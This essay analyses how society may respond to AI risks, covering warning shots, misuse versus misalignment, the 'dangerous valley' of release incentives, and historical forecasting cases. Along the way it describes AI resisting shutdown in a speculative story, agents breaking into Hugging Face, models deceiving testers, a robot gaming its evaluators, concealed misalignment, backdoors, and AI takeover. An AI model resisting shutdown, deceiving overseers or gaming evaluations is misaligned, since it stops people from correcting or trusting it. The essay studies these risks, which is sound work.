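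Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every dangerous system sets off an alarm, and so do half of the harmless ones. While only 5% of systems are dangerous, about 10% of alarms come from dangerous systems, and dismissing an alarm is reasonable. Once half of all systems are dangerous, two-thirds of alarms come from them. People who still assume 10% are mistakenly treating an old rate of false alarms as fixed, though they haven't been foolish at any particular moment.

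Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing company Apollo Research, imagined a society with this habit in *The next decades might be wild* (2022). The story is speculative, and he had little confidence in its details. In it, hackers steal a drug company's AI model in the 2030s and publish it. Unknown people then use the model to design a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. About 1,000 people die, and the outbreak stops only because the pathogen kills its hosts faster than it spreads. Parliaments pass no major legislation, and people forget the incident within a week. Elsewhere in the story, a medical AI hacks a computing cluster and resists shutdown until people destroy the facility. Other AI failures cause billions of dollars of damage and leave the news within days, as oil spills did in the 2010s.

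Schubert's objection that people fear a new and growing technology more is strongest against the comparison with oil. Oil spills are familiar accidents in an old industry, and people don't expect tankers to become much more dangerous each year. Even so, some spills do prompt action. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues how people have reacted to past disasters, records that the spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. In the same catalogue, the evidence that extreme weather raises people's concern about the climate is mixed, and the effect of such weather on policy is even less clear. One difference is that legislators can order a tanker's owner to fit a second hull, but no single company is responsible for a heatwave.

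In Hobbhahn's story, people demand regulation of AI companies as they did of banks after 2008, but governments are afraid of losing tax revenue and pass laws that achieve almost nothing. This seems more plausible than the public's week-long memory, and Schubert's point about fear doesn't rebut it, because governments can still pass useless laws when voters are frightened.

Proponents of the Lemoine effect rely mostly on incidents that did little or no harm. A society that has become numb and one that is sensibly waiting for something worse would both react little to those. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether, as incidents accumulate, people react less to the same amount of harm. The incidents of 2026 are a better place to look for this than Sydney's threats.

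### A warning from a system too weak to win

In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people may learn the wrong lesson even from a disaster that everyone notices. A superintelligent system that intended to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any AI disaster with survivors would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the survivors would draw conclusions about weak systems.

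Suppose that a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon that devastates the population. AI companies might say that the real danger had always been the wrong people using AI, so the public must let the companies hurry to build better AI for defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the companies might say that it was too stupid to see through the trick and that a more intelligent system is needed. Acting on either conclusion would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most dangerous. In the formula, the share of misalignment risk that the action removes would then be negative. If the faster work raised that risk by a fifth, the 8% in the earlier invented example would become 9.6%.

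They offer two precedents. After Covid-19, experts could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. Even so, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to do so and now had an excuse.

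People might not learn that AI caused a disaster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise cost and suffering. Local news outlets report the deaths one hospital at a time, and the hospitals blame a power cut or a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still paying attention debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

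There is a good reply to the first step of the argument, which assumes that all AI systems that want power will wait until they can win. In a discussion headed *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant gave only a 10–20% chance that all AI systems would share the aim of taking over the world, so that a failed takeover would be the only frightening thing anyone saw. The participant thought it more likely that developers would meet many lesser failures and eliminate them one by one, and that the experience would radically change the AI community. But the participant also conceded that this process would leave only the patient and treacherous failures, and that people would then have to generalise from failures they had seen to ones they had not. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had a similar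 worry. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes her as saying that those agents made little effort to hide, and she was not sure that such a clear warning would come again in time.

A wrong lesson can also lead to a useful measure, since access restrictions and monitoring adopted against bioweapons would constrain a misaligned system too. It matters more whether the disaster leads people to restrict AI or to build it faster, and that may depend on who has a plan ready. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Iraq that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned, provided that people in government were already prepared. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise treats the response as undecided, and infers that people who prepare for a warning shot could have a lot of influence over the response. This claim is weaker than saying that the public will learn the wrong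 lesson, but it seems better supported, since two historical analogies can't establish a general rule.

### Harms that never become an event

The arguments so far concern incidents, but *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a catastrophe that might not include any. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power. Each replacement may be a sensible decision for the firm or ministry that makes it, and those that hold back lose out to competitors. The effects also spread from one institution to another. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens.

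This happens gradually, so nobody can point to the day of the disaster. One natural reply is that slowness helps. People who lose their jobs to AI will know that something is wrong even if no system goes rogue, and they can still vote. Unemployment could create the political will to restrict AI even if nobody has died. A slow process also gives society many chances to respond. Ten independent attempts that each avert 20% of the remaining risk would avert 89% of it in total.

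That calculation assumes that the tenth attempt is as strong as the first. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe people losing the influence they would need to respond. If each attempt is only half as effective as the one before, averting 20%, then 10%, then 5%, all the attempts together never avert more than about 35%, however many follow. Voters might also respond to the wrong part of the problem. A government could remove their main grievance by compensating them generously for lost wages, yet leave them just as dispensable. The reply therefore works only if people act while their labour and votes still matter, and early job losses make that more likely than the argument's proponents sometimes allow.

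### Pessimism about the remedy alone

Bensinger doesn't know whether people will panic and ban a lot of AI, but his pessimism doesn't depend on it. He thinks panic might delay superintelligence by five years or, surprisingly, twenty. He would still very much expect catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035, because people would still have to work out how to align such a system. They would also have to solve what he calls the deployment problem, which is how to stop every group from using dangerous AI disastrously once several can build it.

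Schubert objected that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting ruin concerned AI systems and only one concerned society's response. He thought the reasons worked better as a warning than as a prediction. He also argued to Bensinger that nobody should be very confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on how society responds, which nobody knows.

Bensinger agreed that there was a tension, and called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he argued that when a problem requires a response far beyond anything civilisation has managed before, one can be fairly confident that the response won't come, even without knowing what will happen instead. His conclusion follows from the formula if his premise is right. If the gross risk is 80% and even prompt, determined action would remove at most a tenth of it, the residual risk is between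 72% and 80% whatever people do, so ignorance about politics hardly matters. If action could remove nine-tenths, the same ignorance would leave a range from 8% to 80%, and Schubert would be right.

The two disagree mainly about how much an effort could achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares support the pessimistic answer by comparing AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and to fix the design. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but nobody can give a comparable account of what went wrong inside it. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* draws the opposite lesson from aviation, arguing that accidents are useful above all because they give engineers real failures to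 study, in detail that theory can't supply. Both could be right about aircraft, but they disagree about whether AI researchers can learn to diagnose failures as well as aircraft investigators do.

The value of the extra years gained from a panic depends on what researchers can do with them. To use invented figures, a 3% chance of solving alignment in each extra year would give a 46% chance over twenty years, while a 0.5% chance would give about 10%. Bensinger's expectation of catastrophe in 2055 requires something like the lower figure, which he justifies by noting that many attempts at alignment have already failed. But those attempts came from a small field, and a frightened society might fund a much larger one.

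Moskovitz also argued that the deployment problem is itself part of society's response. Bensinger thinks his pessimism needs only weak claims about people, such as that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. This claim is weak because even if each company independently had only a 5% chance of using it, the chance that at least one would is 92%. But regulation, security and decisions about whether to publish models all affect how many companies could use it. With three companies instead of fifty, the chance falls to 14%. Bensinger expects hardware and software to keep improving and the technology to spread by default, so governments would have to hold the number down for as long as the danger lasted.

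## Whether misuse or misalignment would draw the stronger response

Anyone ranking misuse against misalignment has to judge which would draw the stronger response. Misuse might, because police can arrest the culprits, while developers treat misaligned behaviour as a fault to patch before the next sale. But misalignment might instead, because nobody wants a machine that disobeys its owner, while some powerful people would like one that helps them do harm.

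### The case that misuse draws more

When someone uses an AI system to poison a reservoir, police have a suspect to catch, journalists have victims to interview, and murder is already a crime. *Alignment is not all you need* describes the view that existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can handle most misuse, and that better security for critical infrastructure can handle much of the rest. On this view, misalignment remains hard because researchers are still unsure how to solve it after years of work.

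Society can also start responding to misuse earlier, because a malicious person can do harm with a fairly weak system, well before any system is capable enough to do serious harm by itself. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* gives the example of image generators. The makers of DALL-E prevented users from creating pornography or pictures of famous people, but both were among the first things people made with Stable Diffusion, which soon became available to everyone. The essay concludes that misuse is the greater danger and deserves more of the funding. But if misuse comes first, people also get more warning signs and more time to practise stopping it, and they already have long legal and social experience with weapons from blades to nuclear bombs.

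Testers can also measure the capabilities a misuser would need. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they can ask it for help and have a biologist mark the answers. To test for misalignment, they have to learn what the model would do if it had no reason to expect a check. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a related imbalance inside companies. Developers can see gains in a system's usefulness more easily than reductions in its large-scale risks, so they may pay too little attention to the risks.

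The public usually sees misaligned behaviour as a product defect. If an agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep, the user complains and the company retrains the model. Retraining may then remove a warning sign. Guest and colleagues think that Microsoft could have made its Bing chatbot, Sydney, less blatantly misaligned with an existing technique, training on people's ratings of its answers. They suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the technique might not work on more capable systems and a well-behaved Sydney could have given people a false sense of security. The real Sydney made more people aware of the problem and did little harm.

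### The dangerous valley

A repair can also increase the danger. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" of safety levels, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain. A self-interested developer would not release a system very likely to cause a catastrophe, and a very well aligned system would be mostly safe for society. Between these extremes, the developer gets much of the benefit while others bear most of the risk.

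Some invented numbers show how wide the valley can be. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a system and lose its entire value of $100 billion in a catastrophe. It expects to gain from the release if the chance of a catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain $30 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so it expects to gain only if the chance is below 0.3%. The valley therefore runs from 0.3% to 10%.

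Now suppose engineers reduce the chance from 20% to 5%. At 20% the company would have kept the system in the laboratory, but at 5% it releases the system. Making the system four times safer has therefore raised the risk to society from zero to 5%.

Guest and colleagues add that another valley can occur earlier, when a company decides whether to continue training a system that might be dangerous even before release. Their remedies include licensing and a "windfall clause", under which developers redistribute profits above a very high threshold. If the company in the example had to give away half of its $10 billion, it would still release the system at any risk below 5%. Fines can't solve this either, because the company can't lose more than $100 billion. A regulator could forbid the release, but would need a good estimate of the risk to know when to do so.

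The developer in this story need not be malicious. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* attributes much of the problem to ordinary selfishness. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people would accept some existential risk for a large personal benefit. If developers behave like this, misalignment could remain the largest residual risk even after society puts a great deal of work into fixing misaligned systems.

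### The case that misalignment draws more

Unlike someone who misuses AI, a company or government gains nothing when an AI system takes control away from it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects this common interest to produce cooperation. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he said all countries want to prevent AI from taking over. He thought any country that found a good way to do this would be happy to share it, though national interests diverge on other matters.

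Countries would share the knowledge more readily if it gave their rivals no advantage. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), Hinton also said that the techniques for training a benevolent AI may be "moderately independent" of those for making AI more intelligent. If so, diplomacy would be easier, but the market could not be relied on to make AI benevolent, because companies competing to build more capable systems would not produce benevolent ones as a by-product.

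Fewer people would need to act against misalignment than against misuse. Only a small number of companies can train the most capable systems, and each has reasons to want them to obey. Preventing misuse means restraining everyone who can get a dangerous model. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that anyone with a model's weights can largely remove its safety features using consumer-grade computers and a few hundred dollars.

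Rohin Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, has long been optimistic about developers. As a doctoral student, he gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, according to a summary headed *Rohin Shah*. He based this largely on his belief that progress would be gradual and that researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still thought ordinary alignment techniques would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment, but mainly because he had seen no compelling argument that such misalignment happens by default. This is a reason to think the gross risk is low, but it provides little evidence about how strongly people would respond.

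Loss of control also frightens people, including those in power. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) forecast regulation that would cover the risk of a coup by an AI system. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, referred to "loss of control" in a public speech on AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of such risks specific to AI. She doubted that it proved a concern with misalignment as safety researchers understand it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. The speech might lead to more safety research, or only to tighter control of the industry.

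### The bad principal

Some people benefit from the misuse of AI, and some of them are in charge. The MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises an essay in which Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI, not from AI directly.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to using "misuse" for both terrorists and rulers. Terrorists might gain a new destructive ability, while people who are already powerful might gain far more power over everyone else, as when a head of government uses AI to stage a coup and then make the regime permanent. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can secure their servers against thieves, but neither measure does much to stop anyone the company or the state has authorised to use the system. Shlegeris recommends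 transparency, because a small group will find it harder to seize power if more people know what is happening inside AI companies.

Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows. Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, they argue that better alignment makes the system more useful to a malicious principal. It also makes the system less likely to fail catastrophically, so a dictator who would have been afraid to depend on it can use it for mass surveillance. But alignment makes misuse harder when the misuser is someone other than the principal. For example, a chatbot aligned with a well-meaning developer will refuse to help a customer build a bioweapon.

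Safeguards meant for customers might hinder insiders slightly. A chief executive planning a coup would need a version of the model without the refusal training, because the ordinary one would refuse to help, and the company could require several people to approve access to that version. But this only works against flagrant crimes. The model may never refuse a ministry that wants help sorting its citizens' messages, and a government can take over the company along with its approval procedure. If these safeguards are as weak as they look, society could solve misalignment while misuse by the powerful gets worse.

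### Four cases compared

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* lists conditions under which people tend to sleepwalk into a disaster. Applying these conditions gives different results for different kinds of misuse and misalignment. The entries below are judgements.

| Condition | Terrorist misuse | Misuse by a state or company leadership | Visible misalignment | Concealed misalignment |
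|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast for a reaction | Partly: attacks are fast, but preparation takes time | Partly: surveillance grows slowly, but a coup is fast | Rarely | Possibly: the first clear sign could be the catastrophe |
| Uncertain or hard to observe | Partly: testers can measure abilities, but plotters hide | Often, inside a closed organisation | No | Yes |
| Not salient enough | No | Partly: supporters may welcome it | Partly: people see a faulty product | Yes, until it causes harm |
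| Conflict or free-riding | Some: one developer can publish a dangerous model | Severe | Some: companies hurry to release | Some: a careful company falls behind |
| Harder than people first thought | Partly | Mainly a political problem | Partly | Probably |
| Likely response | Strong | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak |

Hardly anyone defends terrorists, so governments can agree on the aim of preventing misuse even if they argue about the means. The main weakness is free-riding. Even if ten developers guard their models carefully, an eleventh can undo much of their work by publishing the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

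When leaders misuse AI, conflicts of interest matter most, because the people with the power to act often benefit from the misuse or work for those who do. Citizens may notice a coup at once and hate it but be unable to stop it. Rival states are freer to react, but they may do so by building the same tools.

Visible misalignment costs companies money, so they have a reason to correct it, though perhaps only until the system is safe enough to sell. If the misalignment is concealed, a company that would be eager to fix it might still do nothing, because it does not know the problem exists.

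People who expect misuse to draw the stronger response are mostly comparing misuse by terrorists with concealed misalignment. Those who expect misalignment to draw it are mostly comparing visible misalignment with misuse by leaders. Both groups seem right about the cases they compare, so the overall answer depends on how much of the misuse risk comes from terrorists rather than leaders, and how much of the misalignment risk is concealed rather than visible.

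To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose responses avert 80% of the risk from terrorists and from visible misalignment, but only 20% of the risk from leaders and from concealed misalignment. Suppose also that the gross risks are 10% for misuse and 8% for misalignment, and that the subtypes don't overlap.

| Gross misuse risk | Gross misalignment risk | Residual misuse risk | Residual misalignment risk |
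|---|---|---|---|
| 8% terrorists, 2% leaders | 2% visible, 6% concealed | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 3% terrorists, 7% leaders | 6% visible, 2% concealed | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| 3% terrorists, 7% leaders | 2% visible, 6% concealed | 6.2% | 5.2% |

In this example, changing the mix of subtypes is enough to reverse the ranking, even though the size of each risk and how well society responds to each subtype stay the same. In the last row, most of both risks comes from subtypes that society responds to weakly, so both residual risks are large. This row may be the most realistic, because the most destructive misuse may need a state's resources and the most dangerous misaligned system may be the one that hides best. Experts who rank "misuse" without knowing whose misuse the question means may be answering different questions.

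### Whether the incentive to fix faults reaches concealed ones

The argument that misalignment would draw the stronger response relies on owners wanting obedient systems. They would want concealed faults fixed too, since a company's own managers would suffer if its system turned against people. But customers report visible faults for free, whereas a company has to pay researchers to look for a concealed fault that may not exist.

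Training can even turn a visible fault into a concealed one. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Human evaluators rewarded it based on what they could see, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Suppose a company has 100 models, of which 80 are sound, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave only when nobody is checking. The company retrains the 15. Twelve become sound, but three learn to misbehave only when nobody is checking. The number of misaligned models has fallen from 20 to 8, so the company has done some good by following its incentives. But the number of concealed cases has risen from 5 to 8, and all 100 models now look sound.

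In 2023 Guest and colleagues described deliberate deception of this kind as hypothetical, because existing systems did not seem capable of it. Developers have since caught models deceiving their testers, so that judgement is out of date.

Shah would reply that developers learn from smaller failures. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he expected AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction. He presumed that developers would learn from these failures and not just fix the surface problem and redeploy the system, though he was fairly confident that several people would disagree on this point. In the 2026 interview, as Wiblin quotes him, he said that developers must produce a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change made for safety can have unexpected effects on the others. This gives those who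 disagree some support, because an engineer in that position has good reason to choose the smallest change that makes a complaint go away.

Regulators could require the searches that customers don't ask for. Barnett suggested altering a model's weights so that it behaves as if "drunk" and then questioning it, or making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one will expose the others. But when he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected nobody to adopt, Habryka named any evaluation system robust to deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment that a system hides during training and testing. Barnett's forecast and Habryka's could both come true, because a government can require sensible tests that a deceptive model still passes. On present evidence, the owner's incentive is only a weak safeguard against concealed misalignment,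 because a company can have a motive to look without knowing that there is something to find or having a reliable way to find it.

### When a response to one danger affects the other

The claim that nobody gains from misalignment also needs qualifying because a developer can gain by risking an AI takeover, even though nobody gains from the takeover itself. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Hinton said that a takeover would be bad for everyone, but that competition between companies and between countries made the development of such systems inevitable.

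A commenter on a forum post by Simeon described why a developer might keep racing. If a catastrophe is far from certain and someone else would probably cause it anyway, racing faster might add only 0.03% to the risk for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future. The commenter thought it would be hard to persuade such a developer that the race was suicidal, but much easier to convince the public and policymakers not to tolerate the risk, because even a 1% chance of a takeover would probably be enough to persuade them. Companies may therefore respond less to misalignment than their common interest suggests, unless governments make them.

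Simeon was writing about developers who worry mostly about misuse. If a company's leaders also think themselves morally better than anyone else who might build AGI, it makes sense for them to build it first. But a race leaves less time for alignment, so this response to misuse makes misalignment more likely. On Simeon's account, most other measures help against both dangers. They include audits, licences, control over computing power and protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

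*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* assumes a very large overlap of this kind. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if someone develops AGI by 2070. The essay lowers this to well below 5%, a cut of more than two-thirds, partly because humanity might not survive misuse long enough to face misalignment. A commenter objected that this would require misuse of weaker systems to be an existential catastrophe in its own right, which they doubted.

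Most of the reduction would therefore have to come from two other effects the author mentions. Learning to stop misuse would make alignment easier, and the difficulty of stopping misuse might slow AI research, as moratoriums slowed research on nuclear and biological weapons. The author reasons that if a system won't do harm even when a cunning adversary orders it to, it almost certainly won't do harm that its user never intended. Another commenter replied that this combines two tasks: building a system that avoids harmful acts whoever commands it, and keeping malicious people from commanding it. Success at the second task doesn't solve the first, so police work against terrorists would leave most of the misalignment risk in place.

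### Ngo's objection to the distinction

Richard Ngo, drawing on his research at OpenAI, would stop sorting AI dangers into misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argued that the distinction loses its value as AI systems change from tools into agents, because people will then misuse them mainly by telling them to do something autonomously. After that, events may look the same as if the system had set out to do harm without being told to.

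Engineers would do much of the same work against misuse and misalignment, using similar equipment to monitor what AI systems do and what users ask of them. To check for either deceptive alignment or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a saboteur has planted, they look for inputs that make a system radically change its behaviour. Ngo also compares jailbreaks with steganography, the passing of hidden messages between AI systems. In both, an input leads a system to do something bad, although a person usually writes the jailbreak and another AI system produces the hidden message.

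Ngo thinks the actor involved matters more to governments. A government that expects terrorists to make bioweapons has a reason to restrict open-source models. But he notes that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. States with such programmes will have AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so a government that fears them might want more open-source models to help with defence. Misalignment varies just as much. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one a company has deployed to a million people or one a major military uses widely.

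Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, and those trying to stop it would usually not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge. He hopes that a shared term will keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps, one afraid of small groups with access to AI and the other afraid of large institutions that control it.

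The four cases partly support Ngo. Although terrorist misuse starts with a person and visible misalignment with a machine, both draw fairly strong responses because people can see them and few want to protect them. But the remedies overlap less than he suggests. Better alignment helps when a system disobeys its owner but makes matters worse when the owner is the problem, so anyone funding alignment research needs to know who controls the system. The threat of prison might deter a chief executive, but there is no reason to think it would deter a model. Monitoring guards against misuse by a company's leaders only if someone outside the leadership sees the results.

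Ngo's definition also leaves out dangers that a ranking should include. A company that releases a system from within the dangerous valley is trying to sell a product, not grab power. And if a government uses AI to watch its citizens under laws it passed itself, people will disagree about whether it is a misaligned coalition, because they disagree about what makes power legitimate.

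## What past warnings and forecasting studies show about sleepwalk bias

Sleepwalk bias is an error in forecasting, so whether a disaster was averted is evidence about the bias only if someone forecast the response. A commenter on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* offered the sinking of the Titanic and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union as examples of the opposite bias. Schubert asked whether these were just cases of sleepwalking or whether people had wrongly predicted that somebody would act, and only the second would count against his view.

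A proper test of sleepwalk bias needs a forecast of society's response, made in advance, and a record of what people then did. Suppose forecasters gave each of 50 proposed safety laws a 30% chance of passing, and legislatures passed 30 of them. The forecasters expected 15 to pass, so they underestimated the response, whether or not the dangers those laws addressed went on to cause harm.

The researcher also has to choose the 50 laws before knowing which passed. If forecasters give each of 100 responses a 50% chance of success and 50 succeed, they have made no systematic error. But their forecasts will all look too pessimistic to someone who examines only the successes, and too optimistic to someone who examines only the failures.

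### Six famous cases

The cases below are famous because of how they ended, so they aren't a representative sample for judging how common the bias is. They can still show which way particular forecasts went wrong, and whether Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking (speed, poor visibility, low salience, conflict or free-riding, and unexpected technical difficulty) help explain the errors.

**The year 2000 problem.** Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900. In 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70%, because he doubted companies and governments would repair their systems in time. Companies and governments then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the remaining failures were mostly small. In one, a laboratory in Sheffield sent wrong Down's syndrome test results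 to 154 pregnant women. Hardly any of Schubert's conditions held, since everyone knew the date, engineers understood the fault, and a company that neglected its own systems would suffer for it. Yardeni's forecast is the clearest example of sleepwalk bias among the six, though he may also have overestimated the damage that unrepaired computers would do.

**The ozone layer.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production, and they soon strengthened it into a phase-out. A team led by NASA calculated in 2009 that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would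 have disappeared by 2065. Scientists advising the United Nations now expect the layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that most observers had thought such a treaty impossible. If he was right, they underestimated the response, but a negotiator's memory of the odds he overcame is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast. Two of Schubert's conditions held at first, because nobody could see the damage and each country could leave the cost to others. Scientists then made the damage visible by measuring the ozone hole, and the treaty made free-riding harder by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it.

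Schubert attributes sleepwalking on climate change to low salience and free-riding. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year to poorer ones by 2020, and reached that sum two years late. Anyone who took these commitments as forecasts expected too much. However, companies repeatedly built far more solar power than the International Energy Agency's central scenarios showed, so treating those scenarios as forecasts led to underestimates. The agency insists that they are not forecasts, a distinction similar to Schubert's between warnings and predictions. In 2015 the United Nations projected 3–3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025 the projection under current policies was about 2.8°C, so society has responded, but only partly.

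In 2003, five years before the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Robert Lucas told fellow economists that they had solved the central problem of preventing depressions. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, said he did not expect trouble in risky mortgages to spread significantly to the rest of the economy. Both men overestimated how well existing institutions would contain the danger. The commenter who mentioned the Titanic thought private traders had made the same mistake, taking greater risks because they trusted the authorities to prevent a crisis. Schubert attributes the sleepwalking to poor visibility, since few people could see how much bad debt the banks held. Once banks began to fail, everyone could see the danger. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue within weeks, and American unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in the 1930s. At that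 point, a forecaster who expected another Great Depression would have underestimated the response.

**The outbreak of the First World War.** More than five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the war. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices in London barely moved until the last of those weeks, which suggests that investors expected diplomats to settle the crisis, as they had settled others in the Balkans in 1912 and 1913. Bond prices are better evidence than recollections, because investors lost money if they were wrong. The main condition in this case was conflict between governments, which responded to the danger by mobilising their armies and so frightened their neighbours into mobilising too. A forecaster who had correctly predicted a strong reaction could still have been wrong about its effect.

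In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for epidemic readiness. Both then lost much of February 2020 in responding to COVID-19, and both went on to have high death rates. The virus spread fast and people without symptoms passed it on, so the threat was both fast-moving and hard to see. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London published estimates of 2.2 million deaths in the United States and 510,000 in Great Britain if governments imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour. The team called that assumption unlikely. The figures were therefore estimates of gross risk, and critics who later treated them as failed predictions confused them with residual risk. Vaccine forecasts were too pessimistic. In March 2020 the American official Anthony Fauci said that a vaccine would take at least a year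 to eighteen months, which many researchers thought optimistic, but Britain began vaccinating nine months later.

The table lists the errors alongside the conditions. Schubert himself linked conditions to climate change, the financial crisis and the First World War, but the other entries are judgements made in hindsight.

| Case | Conditions that held | Error about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Hardly any | Expected too little |
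| Ozone layer | Poor visibility and free-riding, until people overcame them | Probably expected too little |
| Climate change | Low salience, free-riding | Too much from governments, too little from solar power |
| Financial crisis | Poor visibility, until banks failed | Too much from prevention, perhaps too little from the rescue |
| First World War | Conflict, then speed | Expected too much |
| COVID-19 | Speed, poor visibility | Too much from containment, too little from vaccine research |

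Forecasters mostly expected too little sleepwalking where the conditions for a response were weak and too much where they were strong. This fits Schubert's guess that forecasts of sleepwalking vary less than sleepwalking itself, but gives less support to his main claim that people expect too much sleepwalking on average. Even the guess about variation remains uncertain, because choosing cases by their outcomes would produce much the same pattern if forecasters had no bias. The conditions are also easier to identify in hindsight. In June 1914, someone could have pointed to the recent Balkan settlements and argued that the great powers had learned to manage conflict.

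### Prevented disasters that look like false alarms

When people prevent a disaster, others may conclude that the warning was a false alarm, which is known as the preparedness paradox. After January 2000, many people decided that the Y2K computer problem had been a hoax or a money-making scheme, although a successful repair programme would have led to the same quiet New Year.

If people repair a possible fault and nothing serious happens, that is only weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault is dangerous. A dangerous fault causes no serious harm in 90% of cases if it is repaired, but in only 10% of cases if it is not. A harmless fault never causes serious harm. If the fault is repaired and no serious harm follows, the chance that it was dangerous is still 47%, but someone who forgets about the repairs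 will put it at 9%.

A comparison with people who did not prepare would be more informative. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States about the year 2000 problem, and they too had few serious failures. This suggests that part of the American spending was unnecessary. But these countries could also use software that suppliers had already repaired for larger customers, so they had some protection. Scientists understand ozone chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the treaty. Nobody can yet do the same for a world that ignored AI risks, so after a decade without an AI disaster, people might still disagree about whether safety work had succeeded or had never been needed.

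The paradox can also weaken the next response. People who remember a prevented disaster as a false alarm have less reason to heed a similar warning, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the earlier success will expect a stronger response than the one that occurs.

### Adams's law and the problem of choosing cases

Scott Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" says that humanity always avoids the disasters it can see coming, which is a bolder claim than Schubert's. As evidence, Adams listed nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil, the collapse of the American economy under its debts, and the famine that Thomas Malthus is supposed to have predicted.

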